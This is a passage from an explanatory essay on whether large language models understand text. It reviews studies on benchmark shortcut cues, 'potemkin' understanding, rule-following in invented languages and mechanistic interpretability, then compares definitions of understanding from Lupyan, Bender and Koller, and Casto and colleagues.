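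| What remains | Measure | MNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| All but the nouns | Share kept | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | Share kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style questions when the nouns were removed. Seven were also tested with only the nouns and verbs left in, and they kept less of their accuracy on the MNLI-style questions in that version. Both results are expected if models use cues such as "not" when they are available. The models could not have memorized these questions.

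The cues explain only part of the performance that remains without nouns, though. The models kept an average of 61% on the MNLI-style questions and 48% on the others, so removing the best-known cues lowered the average by only about 13 points. The remaining 48% could come from cues that nobody removed, such as words shared by the two sentences, or from sensible inference, since a careful reader might guess that "The left at once" contradicts "The waited".

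On complete questions without the cues, the models got between 138 and 145 of the 148 right. The wording of the hypotheses makes these scores hard to explain, because the hypothesis-only program scored 41.9% on the same questions. A model that uses cues can therefore also draw the inference without them.

This is good evidence of comprehension, but the text was easy. Most premises were single sentences, and the researchers discarded any question on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. Most questions had only one human label, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English. Word overlap might also have helped the models.

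A model can also get a damaged question right because it knows the subject. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test, five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passage, although the questions contained few usable cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score can neither confirm nor refute understanding, and they regard understanding as a matter of degree.

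### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that passing a test made for people does not show that a model understands. Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake.

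They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example or definition as right or wrong. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

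The guarantee covers only interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. A model might answer every question in $S$ correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when writing an example to order and 40% when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The paper doubles this last figure, to 0.55, so that guessing scores 1.)

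In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not. This looks like competence without performance, because the model could apply the concept when checking a poem but not when writing one.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a sign that a person can use the concept, and they give examples of mistakes they think no such person would make. The study's main weakness is that it relies on this assumption without giving the tasks to people. Many students can define iambic pentameter and still write a bad line of it, so some of the models' failures may not be unique to machines.

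The researchers anticipated part of this objection and also tried requiring several correct uses of a concept along with the definition, which helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten further questions right. That is a severe standard, since a model that was right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

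In a second, automated test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its answers in a separate conversation. In about 31% of cases, its grade did not match what it had set out to write. A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the answer was wrong. In the paper's illustration, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer as wrong.

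Such a slip still matters, because someone with a firm grasp of family relationships would rarely make it, but it is weaker evidence that the model's concept of cousins is unlike a human's. In a simpler test, models judged examples they had written themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so under 2% of the time. Evidently not all language models are as inconsistent as GPT-4o, and all the models in the study are now old.

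### Following the rules of an invented language

If models only reproduced familiar word sequences, they should fail when correct answers look nothing like ordinary text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models and asked them to write in those languages without examples of correct output. "Stochastic parrot" is a common name for the view that language models only recombine text according to how often words occur together.

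One task was to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language of digits and punctuation. The prompt spelled out the digits as words, so the model could not copy the symbols. The first sentence works out as follows:

| English | Code | How the rules produce it |
|---|---|---|
| her | 354 | 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female, 4 makes it possessive |
| mother's | 756 | 7 is a male parent, 5 makes it female, 6 makes it possessive |
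| cat | 8 | 8 is a cat |
| was happy | 95! | 9 is "to be", 5 also marks the past, ! marks a positive feeling |

Zero stands for a space and a dash ends the sentence, so the answer is 354075608095!-. To produce it, a model has to infer that 5 means "female" in one place and "past" in another. The task has about 17 such rules.

The researchers ran each task 50 times with each of five set-ups. They measured how similar the output was to the answer key on a scale from 0 to 1. On the digit language, the median was 0.65 for Qwen3-32B when it reasoned first, and it sometimes got the translation exactly right. GPT-4o managed only 0.06, while OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. (The main text names GPT-4o, but the paper's list of models has GPT-4.)

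Another task tested whether models merely repeat unusual symbols from the prompt. Each prompt contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw", and an instruction to write either an ordinary English story or a story in a new language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2% with the first instruction and 57% with the second. For Llama 3, which had no training in following instructions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

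In the third group of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each verb. When also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs. They could not have done this just by continuing familiar phrases, since verbs that occur near one another in English are usually related.

The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for distinctive strings from the tasks and found no sign that the models had been trained on the answers. The results are strong evidence against the crudest version of the parrot view. They also bear directly on reading, because the model has to combine and apply information from the prompt, as it would with a passage. A model that only looked for the sentence most similar to the question would fail the tasks in the digit language.

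However, Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show only that some models can follow abstract rules some of the time. Most of the set-ups failed badly on the hardest task, and the one that did well wrote out its reasoning first. They also argue against an extreme view. Someone could accept that models follow abstract rules and still deny that they understand "cat", because the digit task only requires replacing the word with an 8.

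### Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can also look for understanding in what a network computes. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort findings of this kind into three levels: having a concept, keeping track of the state of the world, and grasping a principle.

Their example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers found a pattern of internal activity that became strong when the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it was a name, a description, a text in another language or a picture. To test whether the pattern affected the model's behavior, they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. The model then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about its physical form.

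Some cite Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, as evidence that language models can represent the state of the world. Each move can flip many of the opponent's pieces, so the current position is hard to work out from the list. The network still predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening its designers had left out of training. Researchers outside the design team could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal values with near-perfect accuracy. When they altered those values to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal only in the altered position.

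That is much better evidence than the attention weights in Parikh and colleagues' models, because the researchers changed the internal representation and the output changed to match. To test reading comprehension this way, researchers could find the values that represent the flooded road in Mei's story, change them to represent a dry one, and check whether the model now answers that the bus leaves early. None of the main examples that Beckmann and Queloz describe does this with a passage and a question.

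Their example of a principle is a small network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where counting past 112 returns to 0. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them with a formula from trigonometry:

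$$\cos(\omega a + \omega b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b, \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and $k$ is how many times the angle goes around the circle as the numbers go from 0 to 113. In simplified form, the network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{113}$$

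The correct answer makes every term equal to 1. With only $k = 1$, the number next to it would score 0.998, which is almost as high. With only $k = 50$, that neighbor would score −0.94, but some other number would score close to 1. The network used five values of $k$, so only the correct answer scored high on all of them.

This network kept changing after it had memorized its examples and its error on them was close to zero, because training also penalized large parameters. The penalty favored a compact rule over thousands of memorized sums. It would probably not have helped the hint-trained reading models, because copying a stated answer is already a compact rule.

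Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side in language models, from memorized text and crude rules of thumb to general principles, and they do not claim that models always work at the highest level they can reach. Near the end of a game, when simpler rules are enough, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board. Some language models contain a mechanism for valid logical arguments, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises sound absurd.

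This mixture would explain how a model can rely on the word "not" in one question and draw a proper inference in the next. It could also explain why GPT-4o detected that its own poem did not rhyme, if writing and checking use different mechanisms.

In work they review, researchers identified and removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to answer questions about a text it was given. Reading therefore seems to depend more on general mechanisms than on stored facts. But matching words is also a general mechanism, so this does not show that the model understood the text.

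### What people mean by understanding

The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. The psychologist Gary Lupyan holds that to understand language is to use it successfully. On this view, a model would understand the story of Mei's trip if it could answer any reasonable question about it, explain its answer and adjust it when the story changed, whatever went on inside the model. The relevant evidence is performance on a wide range of new tasks. Current models' answers to the new inference questions count in their favor, and failures to apply a correctly defined concept count against the models that made them.

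Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping how things are connected. They look for internal structure that corresponds to the subject and that the model uses to produce its answers. To show that the model uses this structure, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. A model that had only memorized the answers could pass an exam but fail this test.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it has the words but not the things they are about. On this view, better answers to written questions would not show that such a system understands what it reads. They accept that training data connecting language to the world could make it possible to learn meaning.

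Many current models also train on pictures, which meets part of this condition. The bridge pattern in Claude responded to photographs as well as words, so the model had linked the bridge's name to its appearance. But pictures do not supply a speaker's intention, and most of what a model learns about floods or postage stamps probably still comes from text.

*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shallow from deep understanding. In this account, the brain's language areas work out the words, the grammar and an approximate meaning. For deep understanding, they must pass this on to other areas that build a model of the situation, such as those for thinking about places, objects or other people's minds.

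Part of their evidence is that the language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence. Severe damage to these areas can also leave a person's knowledge of the world intact. To test their proposal, they want experiments that first find a brain area in each person with a known function outside language, then check whether that area responds when the person reads about something related to that function.

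They give GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as one of the clearest examples of a system with only shallow understanding. They do not say that every later model must be equally shallow, and they note that researchers disagree about how much meaning the statistics of text can capture. Their test does not transfer directly to language models, which have no separate brain areas. The closest equivalent might be an internal model of the situation, like Othello-GPT's representation of the board, although Othello is a closed game with simple rules.

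People do not always read deeply either. Casto and colleagues give the example "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but has no coherent meaning. They suggest that shallow understanding may be enough for many everyday exchanges. If so, a fair comparison should measure models against how people actually read, and an occasional careless reading should not be taken to show that a person or a model lacks understanding.

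### Whether patterns and understanding are alternatives

Parikh and colleagues treated learning patterns and understanding language as alternatives. Zimmerman and colleagues disagree. They argue that if patterns can be abstract enough, almost everything a language model does is pattern matching, including following the rules of a language it has never encountered. The important question is therefore which patterns the model learns.

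The addition network could memorize some of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers on its circle, or it could learn the rule that produces them all. Both are patterns in the training data, but only the rule works for new sums. Saying that the network learned "only a pattern" would leave out this difference, which the experiment revealed.

The argument does not show that every general pattern amounts to understanding. A pocket calculator follows the rules of addition perfectly, but few people would say that it understands numbers. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its rule from examples, whereas an engineer built the rule into the calculator, but it is not obvious why the way a system acquired a rule should decide whether it understands it now. A better reply might be that understanding numbers also involves counting things, comparing them and noticing when an answer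 is absurd, which neither the calculator nor the small network can do.

Bender and Koller could also accept that understanding consists of patterns and still object that the patterns must connect words with the world. Patterns among words alone, however abstract, would then not count as understanding. This disagreement is substantial, but it is about what a model trains on and what its internal states refer to, which a reading exam doesn't test.

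Calling a model a pattern learner also does little to explain how it reached a particular answer. The same model might copy a stated answer from one passage, choose "contradiction" for another because it contains the word "not", and infer from a third that a flooded road delays a bus.
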